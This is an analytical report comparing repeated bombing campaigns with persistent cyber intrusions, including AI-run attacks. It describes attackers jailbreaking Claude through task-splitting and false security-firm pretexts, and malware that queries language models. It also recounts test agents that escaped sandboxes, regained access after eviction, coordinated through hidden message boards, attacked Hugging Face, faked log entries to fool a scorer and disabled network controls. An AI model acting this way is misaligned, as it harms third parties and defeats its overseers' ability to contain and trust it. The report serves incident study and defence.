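The raids also weakened Germany's air defences. The synthetic oil plants made much of the country's nitrogen, which was needed for explosives, and national nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons a month to about 20,000 by the end of 1944. Ammunition ran so short that anti-aircraft crews had orders to fire only at planes attacking the site they were guarding, and only if sure of a hit. Fuel shortages also cut pilot training. In terms of the three layers of defence, attacks aimed at resilience also weakened the response, which made the next attack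 easier.

The aircraft industry's success could not make up for the shortage of aviation fuel. In September 1944, Germany accepted 3,375 fighters, its highest monthly total, while aviation fuel from the synthetic plants fell to 5,000 tons. The Survey never established what happened to all those aircraft, but one of its guesses was a lack of fuel and pilots.

### Ukraine's power grid since 2022

The Allies never made Germany's power stations a main target, partly because they believed that engineers could route electricity around the damage. The Survey concluded that this was a mistake because the system had little spare capacity and was slow to repair. Russia has spent four years attacking Ukraine's power grid. Its first mass strike on the grid came on 10 October 2022, according to UNN's *Four Years of Energy Warfare* (2026).

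The figures up to October 2025 below come from the International Energy Agency's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025). UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid* gives the low point of the following winter, citing a report by the Green Deal Ukraine project. The last figure is a forecast by Ukraine's energy minister, reported in Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine races to repair power plants wrecked by Russian missiles before winter* (2026). Reuters could not confirm it.

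| Date | Available generating capacity (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| Before February 2022 | 38 |
| After the first year of war | 19 |
| After the attacks of spring 2024 | 12 |
| Before winter 2024/25 | 15 |
| Before winter 2025/26 (expected) | 17.6 |
| Low point, winter 2025/26 | 10.5–12 |
| November 2026 (forecast) | 19.6 |

The sources differ in which kinds of plant they count, so small differences mean little, but the rise and fall is clear. Ukrainians repair in spring and summer, and Russia steps up its attacks as the cold returns. The Trypilska power station, destroyed in spring 2024, had only recently been rebuilt when 19 drones severely damaged it in September 2025. Here the weather seems to affect the timing of attacks at least as much as the repairs do, because power cuts do the most harm in winter.

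During the 2025/26 heating season, attacks damaged more than 9 gigawatts of capacity and repair crews restored more than 4, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026). The two capacity figures may count some plants more than once. More than 14,000 people worked on the repairs. In January, the economy minister, Oleksii Sobolev, said of the damaged capacity that "much of this was rebuilt, and then attacked and destroyed again" (Volokita, 2026, *Russia has damaged 8.5 GW of power generation since October 2025*).

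Russia also changed its targets. It concentrated on transmission in late 2022 and on power stations in spring 2024, then extended its attacks to gas and heating. In autumn 2026 it began hitting high-voltage lines directly, according to the grid operator Ukrenergo. By November, up to two-thirds of Ukrainian consumers could have been without power at once, in a week when electricity exports rose by just over 40 per cent. Power stations in the west were producing electricity that the damaged lines could not carry to Kyiv and the east. "We have enough power generation in the country," said Maxim Timchenko, head of DTEK, the largest private energy company. "The problem is about transmission." Repairing power stations is not enough for recovery if the attacker can switch to power lines, much as hijackers switched to kidnapping.

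One document suggests that Russia plans its attacks on Ukraine's energy system with some care. Journalists at Schemes, an investigative project of Radio Svoboda, obtained part of an alleged Russian plan from sources in Ukraine's forces. The plan analyses Ukraine's energy capacity and calculates how many missiles, drones and bombs it would take to cut off each major city, according to EMPR's *Russian Drones Massively Attack Energy Facilities in Several Regions, Ukrenergo Says*. The document comes from only one side in the war.

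Repairs appear to be getting harder. Kyiv's combined heat and power plants date from the 1970s and 1980s, and spare parts for them are running low, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter* (2026). Crews had patched up the plants after the previous winter, but an energy analyst quoted in the article assumes that most are now fully destroyed again. Green Deal Ukraine's interviewees estimate a staff shortage of 25 to 30 per cent at critical sites. Air-raid alerts also stop work for hours. *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter* (Mukhina, November 2026) reported that repeat strikes were damaging equipment before crews could finish repairing it, as happened at Leuna in autumn 1944.

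Ukraine's grid has nevertheless held up far better than Germany's oil plants. At its low point it could still meet around 60 per cent of estimated peak demand. DTEK has restarted its plants from scratch more than 70 times. According to CE Report's *Ukraine races to restore power plant hit by Russian strikes*, one Ukrainian power station has been attacked more than 20 times, about as often as Leuna, with up to 90 per cent of its capacity destroyed or damaged. The energy minister still expected most of that capacity to be restored before the next heating season. These attacks were spread over four years, however, whereas Leuna was attacked about as many times within a single year.

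Part of the explanation is that Russia has largely avoided striking the three nuclear power stations still in Ukrainian hands, which supply more than half the country's electricity. Ukraine can also import up to about 2.5 gigawatts from the European Union, and in 2025 it added more than 600 megawatts of small, scattered generators. The Allies spared no comparable part of Germany's oil industry, and no neighbouring country could make up the loss.

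The think tank DiXi Group expects Ukraine's electricity demand to exceed supply in 8 per cent of hours in the winter of 2026/27 if the weather is moderate and Russia destroys little more generating capacity. If the attacks intensify, that rises to 68 per cent, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW*. The forecast for moderate weather leaves out damaged substations and lines, so it probably understates the shortages that existing damage will cause.

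### Large resources and a ground war

The Allies needed 6,552 bomber flights over a year to suppress production at Leuna. At their peak, the Allied air forces had about 28,000 combat planes and 1.3 million people in combat commands. Few attackers could return on that scale, and defenders can increase the losses from each return, as German fighters did over Schweinfurt. Ukraine has become less able to stop repeated missile attacks in 2026 because the United States cut deliveries of Patriot interceptors, Ukraine's only defence against ballistic missiles. An intruder who gets back into a computer network with a stolen password doesn't risk losing aircraft, so these cases provide little evidence about the resources an AI agent would use or lose by re-entering one.

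The ground war also affected both campaigns. Oil fields in Romania and Hungary supplied about a quarter of Germany's liquid fuel in 1943, and Soviet troops took the Romanian fields in August 1944. Heavy fighting on two fronts also used up fuel and tied up the railways. Bombing caused most of the fall in synthetic fuel output between May and September 1944, but the shortage that left tanks without fuel in early 1945 had several causes.

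In Ukraine, part of the first year's loss of capacity came from occupation. Russian troops seized the 6-gigawatt Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, and repairs cannot restore that capacity while they hold the plant. The intensity of the bombing may also depend on the front. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, believes that Ukraine's battlefield gains in 2026 pushed Russia towards trying to win through a winter strike campaign. If so, the worst attacks on the grid came partly because Russia was doing badly elsewhere, and comparing years of heavy and light bombing would mix the effects of the bombing with those of the ground war.

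## Intrusions that people run with AI agents

Keeping a hacker inside a company's network costs far less than sending bombers back to Leuna, but it used to take skilled people who could notice that a login had stopped working and find another way in. The criminals behind Conficker and Emotet did that sort of work themselves. Since 2025, some attackers have handed much of it to AI agents, so a person can now run a persistent, responsive attack without a team.

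### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed a group using Claude to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into "a handful" of them.

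The human operators chose the targets. They got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive tests, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Claude then searched the networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. The operators had to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into the networks, and the final choice of data to take.

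Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one of its examples, the agents worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, the figures were two to six hours and five to 20 minutes. At those rates, one person could in principle keep 18 to 30 such jobs going at once. Claude also kept records of each intrusion, so the operators could resume days later or hand the work to a colleague.

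The real number of jobs would be lower, because Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. Some of the passwords it reported did not work, and some of its important discoveries were already public. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Over ten days, Anthropic closed the group's accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Closing the accounts stopped the attackers from using Claude but could not remove them from networks they had already entered. Claude had created a hidden user account during at least one data theft, and the group had apparently passed its access on to other teams. Anthropic does not say whether those teams kept that access.

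Readers have good reasons to be cautious about this account. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as server addresses, that other investigators could look for. It saw only what passed through Claude, and it does not explain how it measured the work to reach its figure of 80 to 90 per cent. It also sells Claude as a tool for defenders, a use the report recommends. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could.

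The percentage is the least reliable part. The division of labour is easier to believe, partly because Anthropic admits to many errors and few successful break-ins, and partly because later cases look similar.

### Malware that asks a language model for code

An attacker can also build requests to an AI model into the malware itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists five programs that used AI in new ways. Google had seen three in real operations and classed the other two as experimental.

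PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that Google found in June 2025, was meant to ask Google's Gemini model for new code that antivirus software would not recognise. One version told Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour. But its developer had disabled the function that would have updated the program, and Google judged that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a device or a network. Google then disabled the assets connected with it.

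APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. The program queried a model for commands to collect information about the computer and copy documents, then ran whatever the model returned. QUIETVAULT, also in real use, stole developers' login tokens and used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets.

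A program can use a language model without adapting to anything. PROMPTSTEAL's requests to the model were fixed in its code. The model might word the commands differently each time, but the program did not change its plan if a defender got in the way. PROMPTFLUX would have rewritten its code every hour whether or not anyone had detected it. If antivirus software deleted the versions it recognised and the others kept spreading, the malware would be adapting blindly, much as a biological virus evolves.

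Google Threat Intelligence Group's next update, the February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), reports that attackers were getting more done in reconnaissance, deception and malware development, but describes its findings as early indicators and proofs of concept.

### An agent or a long script?

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. The attacker entered through a known flaw in a data-analysis tool, found cloud passwords there and used them to fetch the key to a second machine. From that machine, the attacker copied an internal database. Clark writes in his summary that this took less than an hour, but his timeline runs for about 69 minutes. The last stage took less than two minutes.

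The attack was clearly automated. Clark asks whether somebody had written the commands beforehand or an AI agent was composing them as it went. He points out that later commands used the output of earlier ones. The attacker found a database password in a file and used it in the next queries, and picked a secret from a list that had arrived 20 seconds before. The commands also seemed designed for a program that would read the output and decide what to do next. One block began with a note in Chinese that meant "See what else we can do", while commands were arriving from six addresses too quickly for a person to be typing them.

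Clark concedes that a script could also reuse earlier output if its author had planned for it. He gives more weight to the attacker's choice of database tables, which he considers a guess because nothing on the machine identified the application that owned the database. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the attacker had requested a list of the tables eight seconds before copying the first one and may have read the names there. The stray note is harder to explain away, since a finished script would have no need for a note about what else it could do. Together, the signs make an agent likely but not certain.

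An attack is adapting if its next step depends on what it has just encountered and nobody wrote that response in advance. The best test would be to put an unexpected obstacle in its way. A script would stop or fall back on a prepared alternative, whereas an agent could work out a new one. Sysdig's intruder probably passes this test. It adapted to an unfamiliar network, which is useful to an attacker, but no defender was resisting it.

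Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. If one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected, then prepared it for use again. The human operators intervened mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

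| Case | What changed | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | The wording of its commands | Nothing, as its requests were fixed |
| PROMPTFLUX, hourly version | Its own code | The clock |
| Sysdig's intruder | The next command | The output of earlier commands |
| Russian espionage group | Its malware | Detection by a security product |

Only the espionage group's agents were responding to a countermeasure.

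### Rebuilding faster than defenders can detect

A piece of malware is usable for a fraction D/(D + R) of the time, where D is the number of days defenders take to detect each new version and R is the number of days the attacker takes to rebuild it. The same formula gives the fraction of the time that a bombed factory runs.

As an invented example, suppose defenders take 20 days to detect each version of an attacker's tool. If rebuilding the tool by hand takes ten days, it is usable 67 per cent of the time. If agents rebuild it in one day, it is usable 95 per cent of the time. The gap widens if defenders cut detection to two days, with the hand-built tool usable 17 per cent of the time and the agent-built one 67 per cent. Anthropic does not give real rebuilding times, and says only that capable attackers could "at least in theory" now get round detections faster than defenders can develop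 them.

Rebuilding a tool also doesn't help an attacker if defenders look for something that the attacker can't easily change. Clark recommends watching for what an intruder is trying to do, such as reading passwords or copying a database, because an agent can vary its commands but still has to do those things to succeed.

In other cases in the September report, intruders made it harder for victims to recover. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks, tracking 42 targets and getting inside at least 14. At one of them, the hacktivist tampered with the backups, so restoring the old system would have brought the infection back. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters created new passwords and keys inside victims' systems, which would keep working after the victims replaced the stolen ones.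 Skilled intruders used both methods before AI, but now one person could attack dozens of organisations this way.

AI agents also speed up the harm. One ShinyHunters intrusion went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. In the severity model, the growth rate g rises and the stopping rate h falls, and both changes make extreme events more likely.

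It is less clear whether individual attacks have become more severe. Anthropic reports that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, and that none of the operations relied on a completely new technique. It thinks automation lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the possible gains about the same, so attackers will go after more targets, including ones that were not worth the trouble before. That would mean more attacks, but not necessarily larger ones. The cases are the most notable ones Anthropic found, so they do not show what ordinary misuse looks like.

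### Who can take the model away?

An attacker who relies on Claude or Gemini needs continued access to the model, unlike a worm with fixed code, which needs nothing from outside once it is running. The company that runs the model can therefore stop the adaptive part of the attack by cutting off that access. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse.

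The company that runs an AI model can also see what attackers are doing with it. An Iranian group revealed the address of its control server and its encryption key when it asked Gemini to fix a script that contained them. Google Threat Intelligence Group used this information to disrupt the group's campaign.

Stolen access keys weaken this defence. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month using only keys stolen from paying customers, and rotated between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks. Another criminal group's system switched to a victim's keys automatically as soon as it had them. Closing the attacker's own account then has no effect, so somebody has to notice that each stolen key is being misused and cancel it.

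Companies have much less power over *open-weight models*. Anyone can download these models' weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, explains that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the safeguards. Some attackers will still use a model hosted by a company, as APT28 did when PROMPTSTEAL queried an open model through the platform Hugging Face. The host can cut these attackers off, but not those who run the model on their own hardware.

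The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI put the average gap in general capability since January at four months. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer hacking estimate, from October, of six to seven months. The two organisations use different tests, so the higher figure does not mean the gap has started to widen.

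In AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about two months after shutting down GTG-1002. On shorter hacking tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar result. Within nine months of the GTG-1002 campaign, a similar group could therefore probably have run the same campaign on a model that nobody could cut off its access to.

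GLM-5.2 would also have been cheaper. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model. But the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results show how far a model gets when nobody responds. An open-weight model's lag might be larger or smaller against defenders who are trying to remove it.

A countermeasure can give an attacker information. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public because Firefox's developers publish their code. WannaCry's victims, by contrast, had two months to install Microsoft's patch before the attack.

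Defenders can download the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help fight off an intrusion in 2026. A critic quoted in the article replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. This objection seems right for hospitals, whose staff can't replace equipment or interrupt care whenever a new attack appears, but it is less true of a company with its own security engineers.

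### What still separates misuse from misalignment

The espionage group's agents responded to detection, and the hacktivist prepared for the victim's recovery. In both cases people wanted the harm, so neither fits the view that people release static weapons while misaligned AI systems adapt. That view still describes an engineered virus, or malware like PROMPTSTEAL.

The people who run the agents are still a weak point. They decide whom to attack and what to do with the stolen data, and police can arrest them. One ShinyHunters affiliate left a server's address and several passwords exposed. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that ran a round-the-clock search for software flaws were undergraduates. One of them was applying for a job in the security industry and so had a career to lose. Criminals who want a ransom may settle or move on to an easier victim, and others may lose interest,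 as Conficker's operators perhaps did. Arrests and bargains can end a campaign that technical defences only interrupt, as with terrorist groups.

AI makes some of this harder. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it. Anthropic says this no longer works, so finding the right person to arrest or threaten may take longer. An arrest also may not stop an intrusion immediately. The Russian group had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access and copied victims' files without human involvement. Such jobs could continue after an arrest until someone cancelled the access or shut down the servers, though without the operators, nobody would choose new targets or use the copied files.

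## AI agents that returned after being shut out, July and October 2026

People chose the victims in the attacks that used Claude and Gemini. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack. Earlier that month, OpenAI had shut its agents out of one of its internal services, and within three days a new set of agents was misusing it.

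The agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts many open-weight models. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before its staff knew whose agents had been in its systems. In August, OpenAI published a technical report and let outside researchers publish their own. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

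### Notes in a shared service

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in *sandboxes*, computer environments that are supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. The agents still need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal service that stores software packages. On 12 May, an agent in training could not reach a file it needed for its task. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own. By 26 May, agents were using what they learned from the notes to reach the internet.

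In late June, agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives the agent software with a known flaw, which it must use to break in and retrieve a secret string, the *flag*, as proof. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw can't be used that way. In OpenAI's records, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

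On 26 June, agents in the test gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the alert to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The test ran for another week, until the agents' traffic crashed the service late on 4 July.

### Shut out on 5 July, back on 8 July

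This time the responders found signs of a break-in at administrator level. On 5 July they took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of the next day they had blocked the routes they knew about, limited the requests agents could make and told the service's developer about the flaw. Taking the service down must also have cut agents off from the notes stored on it, but that was a side effect, because the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered.

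Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had again reached the public internet through the package service, using a different flaw that nobody had known about. They also had a new message board, which the new restrictions did not prevent because it used a function that the agents needed for installing software.

The later agents were new ones, since each agent stops when its run ends. OpenAI points to training to explain their behavior and does not say that they had read the old notes or knew about the shutdown. Most of the later activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, partly during the weeks when the first message board existed. In the training records, OpenAI found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate and had earned rewards when this helped. This reinforced the habit, and the shutdown did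 not change it because it only removed the agents' access.

The return on 8 July is therefore good evidence that agents re-entered, but weaker evidence that they studied a countermeasure and planned around it. It partly resembles the behaviour of Ofria's simulated organisms, which evolved to get past each test he set. Training had similarly selected for workarounds, although each agent could also plan. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and only a few had to find a gap in the repaired service for the others to use it.

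### Inside Hugging Face

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted the first message on what became the main board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI launched the agents in batches, and more of them found the board as each batch started; they did not copy themselves as a worm does.

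On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early on Saturday 11 July, the same agent found a way to make one of Hugging Face's servers disclose data. After a second agent confirmed that it worked, hundreds of others dropped their own projects to join in, and over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board soon took part. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and within 13 hours agents had administrator access across several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

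The attackers' log held more than 17,000 events according to Hugging Face, and 17,600 according to the internet security company Akamai. Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff closed the flaw, rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. They found no sign that anyone had tampered with public models or published software.

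The defenders first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. They then ran an open-weight model on Hugging Face's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

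Hugging Face ended the intrusion by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July. Most of the agents had already stopped by then, so the cutoff does not explain most of the fall in activity. Wijk and colleagues report that a large share of the runs ended at the same moment around the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they had identified, but they do not know why. The agents' search had also turned up nothing that helped with their test.

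The cut-off was still necessary. On 12 and 13 July, the remaining agents were fewer but got further in. They copied private data, joined Hugging Face's internal network and altered a private code repository, although the change never reached a released product.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the team relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Cotra said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that she half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". The totals for agents and messages come fairly directly from stored records. The accounts of how agents organised themselves are less certain, because the analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint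 of whichever agent they were reading about and may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

### What outlasted the runs

The board remained after an agent's run ended and its working memory was lost. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder. The founder gave it a file of research on ways to cheat, and the new agent became the founder's successor. The successor sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others.

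To help the group, an agent with little of its budget left might volunteer for an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, sometimes after another agent had pressed it to. Other agents set up programs that would report to the board after the agents themselves had submitted their work and stopped running, so the group could still learn from them.

Activity dropped sharply when so many runs ended together, even though the agents' notes were still there. The work could continue only if other agents were running and found the notes.

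On 19 July, agents running a different internal model in a separate test found a stored key and some code that earlier agents had left in a part of the package service that anyone could read. They used these to make themselves administrators. Nobody had kept a program running there in the meantime. OpenAI had not yet discovered the earlier theft of the key, so, unlike the events of 8 July, this was not a return after an eviction. It was more like the way infected USB sticks brought Conficker back to clean computers, except that the agents had to recognise what they had found and work out how to use it.

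Agents may also protect their notes when someone tries to remove them. SiliconANGLE reports that in June a moderator of DSeWiki, a German wiki, found AI agents exchanging messages there and began deleting the messages. The agents could see the deletions and responded by making backup pages. Their activity apparently ended soon afterwards.

### From evicting agents to switching off the model

OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. On 17 July, after reading about the break-in, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about agents moving through OpenAI's internal systems led its staff to investigate, and they recovered files that included Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in.

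The response went much further than the one on 5 July. In the first hours of 20 July, staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They stopped ExploitGym, took the package service out of the research environment and began rebuilding the compromised systems. By 23 July they had reported that every test involving that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version.

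In early July, OpenAI removed the agents' access but kept running the same model in the same kind of test. That shutdown lasted three days, so it would not count towards the stopping rate. Stopping the model kept it from acting on tendencies left by training, but only OpenAI could do that. Hugging Face could block the agents from its systems but could not switch them off, and at first it did not know who could. OpenAI stopped the test 23 days after the first alert in June.

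### A scorer that was not checking

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not submit it because they expected an AI scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not broken in through the specified flaw. They searched Hugging Face for records of other test runs that might reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

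OpenAI gives a simpler motive, which is that the agents were trying to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were less interested in solutions, since many were already confident that their own task had none. On either account, the agents were trying to improve their scores, and attacking Hugging Face did not improve them.

The agents put a good deal of effort into hiding, mostly from the automated scorer. At least a fifth of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests. The reasoning they read was always about fooling the scorer, never people. In practice there was at least one exception, when an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code with a harmless-sounding description.

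The agents did not show that they could hide for long from a thorough search. They were noisy enough to crash a service. They stayed active in OpenAI's systems after 5 July largely because nobody had understood what to look for, and the wider search that began on 20 July soon found their accounts and message areas. Wijk and colleagues admit that highly successful tampering might leave no trace in the transcripts. They think this is unlikely, because they would expect to have seen some attempts that were more sophisticated than the crude tests but not perfectly disguised.

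There is also no evidence that the agents wanted to hurt anyone. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they were inclined to help the other agents and thought this would. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. In one attack on OpenAI's systems, agents planted an altered program for other tests to load, but OpenAI found no sign that any test ran it. The known effects on Hugging Face were copied private data, rebuilt servers and a great deal of lost staff time.

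Agents with administrator access to several groups of servers could have done much more damage by deleting data or altering the software that Hugging Face's users download. As with Conficker, the attackers' aims probably limited the harm more than the defence did. The agents were pursuing a test score, so they had no reason to destroy anything, though they had no particular reason to be careful.

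### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

In October, the AI safety company Trajectory Labs tested what agents would do with an impossible task. According to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, it asked them for the answers to ten problems from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics. The problems did not exist, and the company repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its built-in safeguards on.

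On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for administrators' passwords and confidential test logs. (Punto Informatico counts 80 agents in the test, perhaps including some that left the site alone.) Epoch AI noticed and opened a "hotline" for the agents to write to its staff. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that in three hours the agents sent 36,411 requests to a decoy, about five per agent per minute, along with 487 messages, some of which claimed to come from Epoch AI employees. These counts show how hard the agents tried, but they partly reflect how the agents responded to bait, since Epoch AI had set up both the decoy and the hotline.

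Trajectory Labs discovered all this only when it read the transcripts, and it warned Epoch AI the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the website. Over the following days, Trajectory Labs kept adding restrictions:

| Restriction | What agents did next |
|---|---|
| A copy replaced the real website | Some recognised the copy, found the real site's address and connected to it |
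| Trajectory Labs blocked the addresses they had used | One agent found another address |
| Trajectory Labs blocked direct connections | One agent read the site's public pages through an outside service |
| Some tests had no network, with a dummy control that appeared to enforce the block | Agents tried to switch the control off, and succeeded in all three complete runs |

From 26 October, Epoch AI also agreed to tests in which the agents had internet access, and the agents sent more than 65,000 further requests to its site. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*.

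Some of these agents found a way around an unexpected obstacle, a test that Sysdig's intruder never faced. This is clearer evidence of a response to countermeasures than OpenAI's incident in early July, because the obstacles and the workarounds came within one short series of tests. The agents gained little, however. The outside service gave the agent only public pages, and the dummy control protected nothing. Agents did obtain passwords on a copy of the site that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. The press accounts describe attempts against the real site but no theft of passwords or logs.

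The October agents also used a shared store of software packages as a message board, much as OpenAI's agents had in July. If the October agents did run on Google's model, the behavior is not limited to models trained by one company. But accounts of the July incident had been public for months, and the October agents could have learned the idea from them.

The agents were ordered never to stop, so it is hard to say how persistent they would be in ordinary use. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs says it never asked for break-ins or impersonation, which supports the claim that the agents chose those methods. Trajectory Labs also concedes that it should have had Epoch AI's consent and extra protections before it began.

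Epoch AI has not independently verified which model the agents used, so the link to Gemini depends on Trajectory Labs. The matching figures in the press are not independent confirmation either. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* traces the story to a BleepingComputer article of 16 November, which drew on the two organisations' publications.

### A warning shot, or tests that nobody was watching

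The page for the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, about the Hugging Face attack, quotes the line "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." Cotra told Axios that focusing on more secure test environments is a "losing battle". She argues that a company can strengthen its sandboxes, but in six months its agents will be much more capable, and if they have the same motives they will look for the remaining holes. Her argument depends on the motives staying the same, so training is at least as important as security.

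OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and expects criminals to copy the approach soon. But it also describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In tests after the incident, adding the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

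"Outlier" seems too strong, although those safeguards should matter a great deal. Agents were already leaving notes and reaching the internet in May, and OpenAI's review found that probing of the surrounding systems increased during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Impossible tasks are not especially rare, since files go missing and websites go down. If a hundredfold reduction applied evenly, it would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents would have struggled to do in two days what 700 did, but a single agent had found both the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

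Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped different failures together when discussing the year's incidents. OpenAI's agents escaped from containment, Anthropic and Meta connected tests to the internet by accident, and Britain's AI Security Institute allowed internet access deliberately. "The common failure was that they weren’t being monitored," he said.

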